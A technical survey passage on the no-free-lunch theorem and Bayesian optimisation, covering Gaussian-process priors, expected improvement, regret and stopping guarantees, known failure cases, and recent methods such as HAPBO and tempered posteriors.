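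The main result, 30 evaluations for every order, correctly illustrates the theorem on a very small case, but it covers only fixed orders, which ignore the outputs. If an algorithm may choose its next input based on the outputs it has observed, there are 4 × 3² × 2⁴ = 576 deterministic algorithms on these four inputs, and the theorem applies to all of them. Restricting the 16 functions to the non-decreasing ones is enough to produce differences between orders, without recombining any functions.

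### The dispute about continuous domains

Most functions in earlier sections were defined on the interval [0,1], which contains infinitely many points. In *Continuous lunches are free!*, Auger and Teytaud (2007) asked whether the theorem extends to infinite domains. They proved that the natural extension fails for domains whose inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, although some non-trivial distributions over functions still make all algorithms perform equally well. They concluded that the theorem does not hold for continuous domains.

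*Continuous Lunches Are Not Free* (Vose, 2015) calls this a misconception. Jonathan Rowe, Vose and Alden Wright had proved in 2009 that the sharpened theorem holds for any domain, finite or infinite. Vose traces the disagreement to Auger and Teytaud's requirement that functions be measurable. A function is measurable if, for every level q, the set of inputs where its value exceeds q has a well-defined length. All continuous functions are measurable, and so is practically any function one can write down.

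Vose proves that if a set of measurable functions on [0,1] is closed under permutation, every function in it is constant except on a set of inputs of length zero. If one of the functions were high on a set of positive length and low on another, each of these sets would contain as many points as the whole interval. One could then rearrange the inputs so that the high values fall exactly on a set that has no well-defined length (such sets exist). The rearranged function would not be measurable, so the original set would not be closed under permutation.

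Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, studied random functions on [0,1] and found two cases in which all algorithms perform equally well. In one, the values at different inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. In the other, the function is constant at a random height. The theorem can therefore hold on an infinite domain.

Functions with independent values hardly resemble anything one might want to optimise. If the values are normally distributed, almost every such function is unbounded and has no maximum. Requiring the random function to be measurable also rules this case out. The average of the function over an interval would then combine infinitely many independent values, so the randomness would cancel out completely. Alabert and colleagues show that this is possible only if the value at almost every input is not random.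 Assuming also that the values have finite variance, they prove that the only measurable random functions on which all algorithms perform equally are essentially the constant ones. They found a gap in the proof by Auger and Teytaud, who at one point confuse the randomness of the function with that of the algorithm, but they accept the theorem.

These results do not contradict one another, but their authors disagree about whether measurability is a reasonable requirement. Vose calls it an "artificial constraint" because the sharpened theorem does not need it. But without it one cannot define the average of a function over an interval, and it excludes no function that a searcher is likely to meet. The theorem also does not apply if the function is assumed to be continuous, because swapping two unequal values of a continuous function makes it discontinuous.

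van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, likewise say that the theorem does not apply to continuous functions, but add that this has limited practical value because the class is so broad. The bump argument supports their caution, since it works for continuous functions too. The failure of the no-free-lunch theorem therefore does not tell a searcher where the maximum is.

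### From the existence of rivals to their weights

The no-free-lunch theorem is stronger than the claim that rival functions exist. Zeros at inputs 1 and 2 fit both the function 0010, which has its maximiser at 3, and its rival 0001, which has its maximiser at 4, however probable either function is. The theorem also gives the two functions equal weight, and inputs 3 and 4 are equally good places to look only under that weighting.

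Changing the weights removes this balance but does not rule out the other functions. If the searcher's prior makes 0001 much more probable than the other three functions, input 4 is the better place to look, but 0010 remains possible.

Equal weights amount to a strong opinion about the function, even though they may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. Under them, the values at different inputs are independent, so evaluating one input gives no information about the value at any other. For example, a function on a row of 1,001 inputs might take whole-number values from 0 to 100. At most 21 of the 101 possible values at each input are within 10 of the value at the previous one, so the probability that a function drawn with equal weights never jumps by more than 10 between neighbours is at most (21/101)^1000, which is less than 10^−680. A searcher who adopts equal weights is therefore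 practically certain, before any evaluation, that the function is extremely jagged.

### Whether the theorem matters for real problems

The main objection to the theorem is that real problems are not a uniform draw from all possible functions. The functions that people optimise tend to have some regularity. For example, cell culture recipes that differ slightly usually give similar cultures. Wolpert and Macready agree that the classes of problems practitioners face certainly do not have a flat prior, and write that they chose the uniform average more for theoretical than practical reasons.

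Their reply is that the theorem shows where any advantage must come from. If P(f) is the prior probability of the function f, then the probability that algorithm a observes a sequence of outputs y is

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | f, a) · P(f),

where the sum runs over all functions. An algorithm does well if it produces good sequences on the functions to which the prior gives high probability. Wolpert and Macready describe this as a geometric alignment between the algorithm and the prior. If each of the five non-decreasing functions has a probability of 20%, a first evaluation at input 4 finds a 1 with probability 80%, while one at input 1 does so with probability 20%. For the five non-increasing functions, the figures are the other way round.

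To justify choosing one algorithm over another, a searcher must know which regularity the function has, not just that it has one. Every function on four inputs is non-decreasing if one lists the inputs in a suitable order, so knowing that such an order exists excludes no functions. Wolpert and Macready write more generally that structure justifies an algorithm only if it is "known and reflected directly in the choice of algorithm". They add that no algorithm does better than another when one averages over all possible priors instead of over functions, so the fact that the true prior is not uniform does not favour any particular algorithm.

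The same argument applies to benchmark results, such as the ECP method's success on 30 test problems. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalising from an algorithm's performance on a few sample problems, because this assumes that new problems resemble the sample.

Wolpert and Macready prove that, for any fixed function, running two algorithms and continuing with the one that has done better so far is no better than continuing with the other, averaged over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the observed samples. Most of these algorithms are arbitrary lists of rules that nobody would use, so this average is open to the same objection as the uniform average over functions. To justify the usual preference for the better algorithm, one still has to assume something about the function, and also something about the algorithms.

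## Probability models: what a prior over functions settles

Unlike a prior that gives every function equal weight, a prior that correlates the values at neighbouring inputs lets each evaluation give information about the inputs around it. Such a prior also gives probabilities for where the maximum is, whereas a restriction such as a Lipschitz constant can only give bounds.

### The probability of being the maximiser

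Hennig and Schuler define this answer for minimisation. For maximisation, it is the probability that no other input has a higher value:

p_max(x) = P(f(x) ≥ f(x′) for every x′ in the domain).

p_max(x) is the total probability of all the functions that have their maximum at x. On a continuous domain it is usually a density, so we use it to find the probability that the maximiser lies in a given range. After each evaluation, we update the probabilities of the functions using Bayes' rule and recalculate p_max from them.

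There is usually no formula for p_max, but one can approximate it by drawing many functions from the current distribution and recording where each is highest. If 300 out of 1,000 drawn functions peak between 0.5 and 0.6, the maximiser has about a 30% probability of lying there. Hennig and Schuler use this method as a benchmark for their own faster approximation.

### Gaussian processes

In practice the prior is nearly always a Gaussian process, under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two functions define it. One gives the expected value at each input before any data, which we set to zero. The other, the kernel k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

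k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)),

where σ is the typical size of the function's values and ℓ is the length scale. Values one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values three length scales apart have a correlation of only 0.01.

After exact evaluations with outputs y, the value at any input x still has a normal distribution. Its mean and variance are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y and s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x),

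where K contains the covariances between the evaluated inputs and k(x) contains the covariances between x and each of them. For example, suppose σ is 1 and the only evaluation gave 0.8. One length scale away, the mean is 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.80. Three length scales away, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, as if there had been no evaluation.

The formula for the variance does not include the outputs y, so if σ and ℓ are fixed, the model's uncertainty is the same whether the outputs match its predictions or fall far from them.

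The kernel also determines how rough the functions are. All functions drawn with the Gaussian kernel are infinitely smooth, so this prior excludes every function with a kink. The Matérn kernels have an additional parameter ν, roughly the number of derivatives the functions have, and approach the Gaussian kernel as ν grows.

### A Brownian prior for the five points

Brownian motion is a Gaussian process simple enough for us to calculate the probabilities by hand. The function's change over an interval of length h is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²h, and it is independent of the changes over non-overlapping intervals. The function's distribution between two neighbouring evaluated inputs therefore depends only on the values at those inputs.

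Consider a gap of width h with values a and b at its ends, and a level m above both. To find the chance that the function exceeds m somewhere in the gap, take any path from a to b that reaches m, and reflect the part after it first does so. The reflected path ends at 2m − b and is exactly as probable as the original. The chance we want is therefore the normal density for ending at 2m − b divided by the density for ending at b, which simplifies to

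exp(−2(m − a)(m − b)/(σ²h)).

*Optimistic Optimization of a Brownian* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2019) uses this formula with σ = 1. In the running example, the gap between 0.5 and 0.75 has end values 0.8 and 0.6. For m = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the exponent is −2 × 0.1 × 0.3/(0.25 × 0.25) = −0.96, so the chance is 38%. The table gives the results for all four gaps and the probability that each gap contains the maximiser, which we computed by numerical integration.

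| Gap | Exceeds 0.9, σ = 0.5 | Exceeds 0.9, σ = 1 | Contains the maximiser, σ = 0.5 | Contains the maximiser, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.01% | 11% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 28% | 73% | 42% | 40% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 38% | 79% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.3% | 24% | 0.5% | 7% |
| Any gap | 56% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The chance that the five evaluations missed a value above 0.9 is 0.3% if σ is 0.2, 56% if σ is 0.5, and 96% if σ is 1. All three figures are correct calculations from the same data, and they differ only because the priors use different values of σ.

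Both priors also imply that 0.5 is almost certainly not the maximiser. At m = 0.8, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the path exceeds m in each gap next to 0.5, because a Brownian path fluctuates so much that it rises above its value at any fixed point almost immediately. The simple regret of recommending 0.5, which is how far the maximum exceeds 0.8, is at most 0.24 with 95% probability if σ is 0.5, and at most 0.57 if σ is 1.

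The data do give some information about σ. The five outputs are about 2.5 times as probable under σ = 0.5 as under σ = 1, and over 10,000 times as probable as under σ = 0.2. By contrast, they could not rule out any Lipschitz constant above 1.2. They are informative about σ because Brownian motion is assumed to be equally rough everywhere, so the changes between evaluated inputs indicate how much the function varies inside the gaps. This assumption excludes functions that vary little across the evaluated inputs but sharply between them, such as those the bump construction produces.

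Even with this assumption, five evaluations give a very imprecise estimate of σ. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 1.60, and over that range the chance that the sample missed a value above 0.9 rises from 17% to 99.7%.

### Choosing the next evaluation

The same model can guide the search. Expected improvement evaluates the input where the average gain over the best value so far, M, is largest. Jonas Mockus proposed it in the 1970s. For a Gaussian process, the average gain is

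EI(x) = (μ(x) − M)·Φ(z) + s(x)·φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − M)/s(x),

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The gain is large where the predicted value is high, and also where the prediction is very uncertain.

In the running example with σ = 0.5, the Brownian model predicts 0.76 at the input 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This prediction is 0.04 below the best value so far, but the function might be higher than predicted, so the expected improvement is −0.04 × 0.345 + 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.023. This is about the highest expected improvement at any input, so the searcher evaluates 0.55 next. With σ = 1, the best choice moves to about 0.58 and the expected improvement rises to 0.065.

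Bull points out that this rule is optimal only for a searcher who will stop after the next evaluation and recommend the best input tried. Hennig and Schuler object that it is designed to collect high values, whereas a searcher who will make a single recommendation at the end should try to learn where the maximiser is. Their alternative, entropy search, chooses the evaluation expected to reduce the entropy of p_max the most.

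Expected improvement and entropy search can disagree completely. Suppose there are four equally probable functions. Each equals 1 at a different one of the inputs 1 to 4 and 0.5 at the other three. At input 5, the four functions equal 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The best value so far is 0.5. Evaluating any of inputs 1 to 4 has an expected improvement of 0.125, but identifies the maximiser only a quarter of the time. Evaluating input 5 cannot improve on the best value, but it always reveals the true function. Entropy search therefore chooses input 5, and the searcher can then recommend the maximiser without having evaluated it.

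Two other rules for choosing the next input have well-developed theories. Thompson sampling draws one function at random from the current distribution and evaluates the input where that function is highest, so each new input is a random draw from p_max. The upper confidence bound rule evaluates the input with the highest value of μ(x) + √β · s(x), where a larger β makes the bound higher and so more likely to hold. This rule resembles the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, except that the upper bound comes from a probability model instead of a Lipschitz constant.

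### Guarantees when the prior is right

A prior can be right about a function in two senses. The function may be a random draw from the prior, or it may belong to the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a set of functions about as smooth as the model's predictions μ(x). *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) notes that neither assumption implies the other. For the usual kernels, a random draw is almost surely too rough to belong to the space.

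Vazquez and Bect (2007), in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*, proved that expected improvement converges because it eventually evaluates inputs arbitrarily close to every point in the domain. This holds for every function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and with probability 1 for a function drawn from the prior. The proof requires a kernel for which the model's uncertainty at an input can shrink to zero only if evaluations come arbitrarily close to that input. Matérn kernels satisfy this condition.

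The argument is by contradiction. If infinitely many inputs are chosen in a bounded domain, some must be very close to earlier ones. The model has almost no uncertainty about the values at those inputs, so their expected improvement is close to zero. If the search neglected some region, the uncertainty there would stay above a positive level, and so would the expected improvement. Since the rule always selects the input with the largest expected improvement, it would then have to select one in the neglected region.

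For a fixed prior and functions in the space, Bull proves that the regret falls at least as fast as n^(−ν/d) when ν is at most 1, apart from logarithmic factors. This is almost the best possible worst-case rate. For smoother functions, Bull proves only a rate of n^(−1/d).

Bull's bound also contains a factor that depends on R/σ, where R is the function's norm and σ is the scale in the prior. This factor is 13 if R and σ are equal, about 7,900 if R is three times σ, and over 90 million if R is five times σ. The search still converges if the prior underestimates the function's scale, but the bound may be useless for any realistic number of evaluations.

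For random draws from the prior, the guarantees can be much better than in the worst case. Iwazaki (2025) studied the upper confidence bound rule with noisy evaluations in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*. For the Gaussian kernel and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels, the cumulative regret after T evaluations is of order √T with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors. The best input evaluated therefore has regret of order at most 1/√T, whatever the number of dimensions.

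This rate is possible because functions drawn from these priors rarely have hidden spikes. Each function almost surely has a single maximiser, its other peaks are lower by some positive gap, and with high probability its highest peak is rounded. But the constants in Iwazaki's bound depend on that gap and on the number of dimensions, d, and nobody has an explicit formula for how small the gap might be. Optimisation may therefore still be hard in high dimensions, even though d does not appear in the rate.

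Noise complicates expected improvement because it makes the "best value so far" ambiguous. In *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the average regret per evaluation tends to zero if improvement is measured against the model's best predicted value. They could not prove this for improvement measured against the best noisy output, which may be the best only by chance.

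All these guarantees allow for exceptions, even when the prior is exactly right. Takeno and Iwazaki construct a problem with two inputs, whose values have a correlation of 1/2, on which Thompson sampling can keep choosing the worse input. Its cumulative regret over T evaluations is at least T/2 with a probability no smaller than a constant divided by T^17. That lower bound is tiny, and they do not think it shows that the method is unstable in practice.

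### Stopping with a stated probability

A prior over functions makes it possible to define a good stopping rule, which Solis and Wets saw little hope of finding for random search. In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, Wilson (2024) proposes stopping once some point has a regret of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under the model. To estimate this probability, Wilson draws functions from the model, maximises each, and counts how often the point's value is within ε of the maximum. Wilson reserves part of δ for errors in this estimate, and proves that, under mild conditions, a search with a Gaussian process eventually meets the criterion.

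In the running example, a searcher might stop once the regret is at most 0.25 with at least 95% probability. Under the Brownian prior with σ = 0.5, recommending 0.5 keeps the regret within that limit with 96% probability, so the search can stop after the original five evaluations. With σ = 1 the probability is only 36%, so the search must continue. Wilson warns that with a bad model the rule is liable to stop "much too soon or far too late".

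Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, use the upper confidence bound to decide when to stop, which avoids drawing functions. Suppose the true function lies between μ(x) − √β · s(x) and μ(x) + √β · s(x) everywhere. The upper confidence bound rule chooses the input x where the upper limit is highest. The function's maximum cannot exceed the upper limit there, and its value at x cannot be below the lower limit, so the regret is at most 2√β · s(x). The search can stop when this is smaller than ε. Wang, Wang and Wei tighten this bound, which lets the search stop earlier. The tighter bound applies only if the function is a draw from the model's Gaussian process.

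For a Brownian prior with σ = 1, Grill and colleagues give a method that calculates, for each gap between evaluated points, a level that the path is very unlikely to exceed. The method repeatedly evaluates the middle of the gap with the highest level. When it stops, the regret is at most ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The expected number of evaluations grows like the square of log(1/ε), so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies it by about four. Brownian paths have no Lipschitz constant, so the worst-case bounds for Lipschitz functions do not apply to them.

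Much of a certificate can come from the prior, as an example from economics shows. In *Bayesian Optimization on the Equilibrium Manifold*, Kübler (2026) wanted to know whether a model economy with three consumers and six goods has only one equilibrium. It does if a certain function of three variables is negative everywhere. After 350 evaluations, the highest value found was −0.188. Kübler assumed that the function was a draw from a Gaussian process, which implies limits on its steepness that hold with 95% probability. These limits make it possible to cover the domain with a fine grid and bound the chance of a high value at any grid point. Kübler concluded that the equilibrium is unique with probability 0.941.

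The grid has hundreds of trillions of points by Kübler's formula. The search evaluated 350 inputs, and the Gaussian process supplies the rest of the information. A reader who doubts that the economic function resembles a draw from this prior has no reason to accept the figure of 0.941, even if the calculation is correct.

### When the data set the scale

Searchers seldom know σ in advance and usually re-estimate it after each evaluation. The standard choice is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed outputs most probable. Bull proved that with this estimate, expected improvement may never find the maximum, even for a smooth function in the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

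The running example shows why. For the Brownian prior, we get the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ² by squaring the change across each gap, dividing by the gap's width, and averaging over the gaps. The five evaluations give 1.24/4 = 0.31, so σ is about 0.56. If the true function is the straight-line function h, each further evaluation splits a gap on a straight line, which adds one gap but leaves the sum at 1.24. With n gaps the estimate is therefore 1.24/n, wherever the new inputs are.

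Suppose all the new inputs are to the right of 0.25. With the original four gaps, the chance that the function exceeds 0.8 between 0 and 0.25 is about 1%. With 20 gaps, it is less than one in ten billion, although the searcher has evaluated no new points in that interval. The estimated σ falls because the function looks smooth at the sampled points, and the model then makes almost certain predictions about unsampled regions.

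The estimate goes wrong because h is much smoother than a typical Brownian path drawn from the prior. On such a path, finer evaluations would keep revealing new ups and downs, and the sum would grow in proportion to n. Bull finds the same behaviour for general kernels. There the sum corresponds to R̂², the squared norm of the smoothest function that fits the data, which cannot exceed the squared norm of the true function. Dividing R̂² by n therefore drives the estimated scale to zero as n grows.

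Bull's counterexample, restated for maximisation, has a plateau at height 0 and a lower one at height −1, with a smooth slope between them. Suppose the initial evaluations find the upper plateau. Further inputs on that plateau need only a tiny rise to beat the best value, so their expected improvement shrinks slowly. Inputs on the lower plateau need a rise of 1, which becomes exponentially improbable as the scale shrinks. After some finite number of evaluations, the search never returns to the lower plateau. Bull places a peak of height 1 in a part of the lower plateau that the search never evaluates, so the best value found stays at 0. For any probability below 1, some function makes the search fail in this way with at least that probability.

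Such a function has probability zero under the prior, because draws from a Gaussian process are never constant over an interval. Bull accepts this but considers the function a reasonable one to optimise, and concludes that one should not put too much faith in the model.

### When the prior is too smooth

Yarotsky found a failure that occurs even when every parameter of the prior is fixed. The example uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) on the interval [−1, 1] and the function exp(−x²), restated here for maximisation. The search starts at the maximiser, 0. Yarotsky calculated the first ten inputs that expected improvement chooses, using 300 decimal digits because ordinary computer arithmetic is too imprecise.

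| Evaluation | Input | Value of exp(−x²) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.0036 | 1.00 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | −7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻²² |
| 9 | −4.1 × 10⁻²² | 1.00 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.00 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |

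Yarotsky proves that the inputs converge to 0. The function has the same shape as the kernel, so after the first evaluation the model's prediction μ(x) is exactly exp(−x²), and every later output matches it. The model's uncertainty also shrinks extremely fast, even far from the evaluated inputs. Functions drawn with this kernel are analytic, so their values at infinitely many inputs, however close together, determine them everywhere. The kernel therefore violates the condition Vazquez and Bect need.

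After six evaluations, the model predicts 0.78 at the input 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 0.014. A value above 1 there would be over 15 standard deviations from the prediction. Only inputs right next to 0, where the function is almost equal to 1, have any appreciable chance of beating the best value, so the search keeps sampling there.

This does no harm for exp(−x²) itself, because the search started at the maximum. But we can add an infinitely smooth bump of height 5 between 0.3 and 0.7, an interval that contains none of these inputs. The search then makes the same evaluations and never finds the new peak. This does not contradict Bull's convergence theorem for fixed priors, because a function with such a bump is not analytic and does not belong to the prior's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

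Yarotsky cautions that the example has only one dimension and that many real searches may stop too early for this behaviour to matter. But the Gaussian kernel is among the most commonly used, and engineers rarely have reason to expect analytic functions.

### Rougher kernels, larger scales and random points

Yarotsky recommends a rougher kernel, such as one from the Matérn family. The Brownian prior, which is rougher still, shows how this helps. With σ = 1, the standard deviation at 0.5, halfway between the evaluations at 0.23 and 0.77, would stay at 0.37 however many evaluations accumulated near 0, so expected improvement would eventually have to evaluate a point in that gap. Vazquez and Bect left open whether a suitably rough kernel makes expected improvement converge for every continuous function.

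To solve the problem with estimated scales, Bull proposes estimating σ² by R̂² itself, without dividing by n. In the running example, σ² would then stay at 1.24 however many evaluations the searcher added on the straight lines, and the chance of a value above 0.8 between 0 and 0.25 would stay at 31%. Bull proves that expected improvement then converges for every function in the relevant space, provided that the search spreads out its inputs when all outputs are equal. Someone who believes the model would find this estimate far too large, because R̂² grows in proportion to n when the function is drawn from the prior.

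A third remedy is to choose each input at random with some small probability, such as 10%, and by expected improvement otherwise. Bull shows that this achieves nearly the best possible worst-case rate for every finite ν, even with the maximum-likelihood scale. But in a search of 100 evaluations, only about ten inputs would be random, and there is about a 90% chance that all ten would miss a bump occupying 1% of the domain. Until an input lands on the bump, the model assigns the same probabilities as it would if the bump didn't exist.

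## Experiments with algorithms and people

A searcher cannot tell from the evaluations alone which prior to use, but researchers can compare priors on functions whose maximum they already know. If everything else stays the same, any systematic difference in regret comes from the prior.

### Good and bad advice about the maximiser

Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, present a method that turns written beliefs about the maximiser into a function π, which gives every input a plausibility between 0 and 1. A language model writes the beliefs in a fixed vocabulary, for example that one setting probably works best near 0.6, and a program then computes π from them. This happens once, before the search. The search itself uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement as usual, but multiplies the expected improvement at each input by

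M(x) = 1 − α + α·π(x),

where the trust weight α lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The beliefs therefore affect which input comes next, but leave the model's predictions unchanged.

The main test used 40 tasks in which the searcher tunes a machine-learning program's settings for accuracy. The accuracy of every combination of settings on a grid was already known, so the researchers could compute the simple regret. They ran each search from ten random starting points, with 16 evaluations per run. HAPBO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation shared the same starting points, model and candidate inputs, and differed only in the beliefs.

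In the faithful condition, the beliefs came from a language model, not from human experts. The model read a description of each task that did not name the dataset. The table gives the average simple regret after 16 evaluations, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Program being tuned | HAPBO, faithful beliefs | Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
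| Random forest | 0.15 | 2.43 | 3.87 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| Support vector machine | 0.21 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.45 |

Faithful beliefs cut the average regret by more than two-thirds, but most of that gain came from the random forests. For logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, even random search came within 0.3 points of the maximum, so faithful beliefs could improve the result only slightly.

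In the adversarial condition, the researchers placed a single peak of plausibility at the worst combination of settings for each task. HAPBO started badly, then improved towards the performance of searches that used no beliefs. Only one of the main rival methods recovered better from equally misleading beliefs. Final regret rose with α, and Giroux and colleagues acknowledge that misleading beliefs can still make a short search perform worse than ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

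The damage from a false belief is limited because M(x) never falls below 0.1. Suppose π is 1 in a bad region and 0 at the true maximiser, and α is 0.325, the value HAPBO assigns to medium-confidence beliefs that come only from the language model's general knowledge. The search will still choose the maximiser over the bad region once the expected improvement there is more than 1/0.675, or about 1.5, times that in the bad region. With α at 0.9, it would have to be more than ten times as large. Expected improvement in the bad region falls as disappointing evaluations accumulate there, so the false belief delays the search but does not permanently exclude any part of the domain.

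Giroux and colleagues also prove a bound for exact evaluations, a fixed kernel and a function in that kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. HAPBO keeps Bull's convergence rate for expected improvement, with the bound multiplied by at most

1/(1 − α(1 − π(x*))),

where x* is the maximiser. This factor is 1 if the beliefs give the maximiser full plausibility, however wrong they are elsewhere, and it is never more than 10.

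To test beliefs of intermediate quality, the researchers gave the language model distorted formulas for four mathematical functions with 6 to 15 inputs. The formulas' correlation with the true function was about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. HAPBO had the lowest regret in all three cases, but its lead over searches without beliefs shrank as the correlation fell. The average plausibility of the true maximiser, π(x*), was 0.50, 0.62 and 0.14 respectively. It was higher at a correlation of 0.5 than at 0.9, which suggests that π(x*), the only feature of the beliefs in the bound, does not fully explain how much they help.

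Expert advice helped in a different experiment, where the task was to find the electrode over a rat's motor cortex that produces the strongest response in a given leg muscle. Each search had 12 evaluations. Beliefs from the language model alone did no better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The researchers then added one sentence from an expert, saying that the top row and the two outer columns of the electrode array usually worked best. With this advice, HAPBO needed fewer than half the evaluations to reach about the level that ordinary Bayesian optimisation reached after all 12.

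A language model might also do well on public test problems by remembering their solutions. When the researchers named one of the mathematical functions, the model gave the function's exact optimum. They found no sign of such recall on the 40 tuning tasks, where the model's best guesses recovered about 60% of the difference between an average combination and the best one. They also created a new task to check this further, training a small image-recognition network with 750 different combinations of settings. HAPBO again had the lowest regret.

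### Trusting the evaluations less

The weight α in HAPBO controls how much beliefs stated in advance influence the search. Li and Luo (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, instead reduce the influence of the evaluations on the model. They do this because Bayesian optimisation often concentrates its evaluations around the best point so far. If the model assumes the wrong length scale there, or too little noise, its estimated uncertainty can become much smaller than its actual prediction errors justify. Other promising regions may then get too few evaluations.

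Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each function by its likelihood, the probability of the observed outputs under that function. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power τ between 0 and 1 before multiplying. For normally distributed noise, this is equivalent to dividing the noise variance by τ. If a Gaussian process has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, then after one evaluation the model's standard deviation at that input is 0.05 under the usual rule and 0.16 with τ = 0.1.

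Li and Luo illustrate tempering with a function on [0,1] whose two highest peaks, near 0.40 and 0.60, both reach 0.929. Their search evaluates the input most likely to give an improvement of at least 0.01, starting from the same five points for each value of τ. By the tenth iteration, the highest output was 0.968 with τ = 0.1, 0.819 with τ = 0.5 and 0.817 with the usual rule. Noise raised the first figure above the true maximum, but that search had reached the region around a peak. This single example shows how tempering can help, but not how often it does.

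In Li and Luo's regret bounds, lowering τ shrinks one part, but another part means that a very small τ is not always beneficial. They therefore propose a rule that lowers τ when prediction errors are larger than the model implies and raises it towards 1 as the predictions become better calibrated. Their regret theorem covers a fixed τ but not this adaptive rule.

In *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to Thompson sampling. They show that enlarging the model's uncertainty, which earlier proofs did as a technical device, amounts to sampling from a tempered posterior. They also cite earlier work suggesting that algorithms with the best possible guarantees under a correct prior may perform poorly when the prior is only slightly wrong.

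Tempering makes no difference if evaluations are exact and the model's noise variance is set to zero, because dividing zero by τ still gives zero. It would not have helped in Yarotsky's example, where the model's uncertainty fell almost to zero in regions the search had never sampled. The adaptive rule also cannot respond to a bump that the search has missed, because it relies on prediction errors at evaluated inputs.

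### The length scale in high dimensions

Many researchers believed that ordinary Bayesian optimisation could handle only about 20 inputs without additional assumptions about the function. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) attributed the method's failures to the length scales that standard software assumed.

The average squared distance between two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube is d/6. Under the Gaussian kernel, function values at that distance have a correlation of

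exp(−d/(12ℓ²)).

This correlation falls exponentially with d if the length scale ℓ stays fixed, but doesn't change if ℓ grows in proportion to √d. The table starts from a length scale of 0.5 for six inputs, about the value Hvarfner and colleagues used.

| Number of inputs | Correlation if ℓ stays at 0.5 | ℓ if it grows with √d | Correlation with this ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
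| 24 | 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 124 | 10^−18 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 6,392 | 10^−925 | 16.3 | 0.14 |

With a fixed length scale and many input variables, the model treats the values at most pairs of points as practically independent, much as under the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem. Hvarfner and colleagues found that with 24 variables and ℓ = 0.5, even 5,000 evenly spread evaluations were too few to distinguish the Gaussian kernel from one that treats all values as independent. They also proved that expected improvement then favours points close to the best one found so far.

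Hvarfner and colleagues' remedy was a prior on the length scale whose typical value grows with √d. The data can still change the length scale of each input, but the search starts from the assumption that the function is simple enough to model. With a length scale of 16 on an interval of length 1, changing one input alone has very little effect, although changing thousands together can have a large one. They also fixed σ at 1 so that the model's assumed scale could not shrink during the search.

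They tested the method on five problems with between 124 and 6,392 inputs, including a car-design problem and the control of simulated robots. It clearly beat all the other methods on three problems, including the one with 6,392 inputs. On the car-design problem, it lost to SAASBO, a method that assumes only a few inputs matter. SAASBO also did best on average on artificial functions that depended on only four or six of their inputs, where this assumption was exactly right.

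### Why the longer length scale helps

Later experiments by Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), reported in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, showed that part of the earlier failure was numerical, so the new prior's success is weaker evidence that the tested functions are as smooth as it assumes. To find the most likely length scale, software starts from an initial value and repeatedly moves in the direction that makes the data more probable. With many inputs and a short initial length scale, the likelihood is so flat that the software detects no slope and stays where it started.

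Papenmeier and colleagues therefore changed the initial length scale to √d/10 and fitted it by ordinary maximum likelihood, without a prior. They also added candidate inputs near the best points found so far. They tested this method on four of the same problems. It did better than the version with a length-scale prior on two and slightly worse on the other two. With the usual fixed initial value of about 0.69, the search behaved like random search on the two largest problems.

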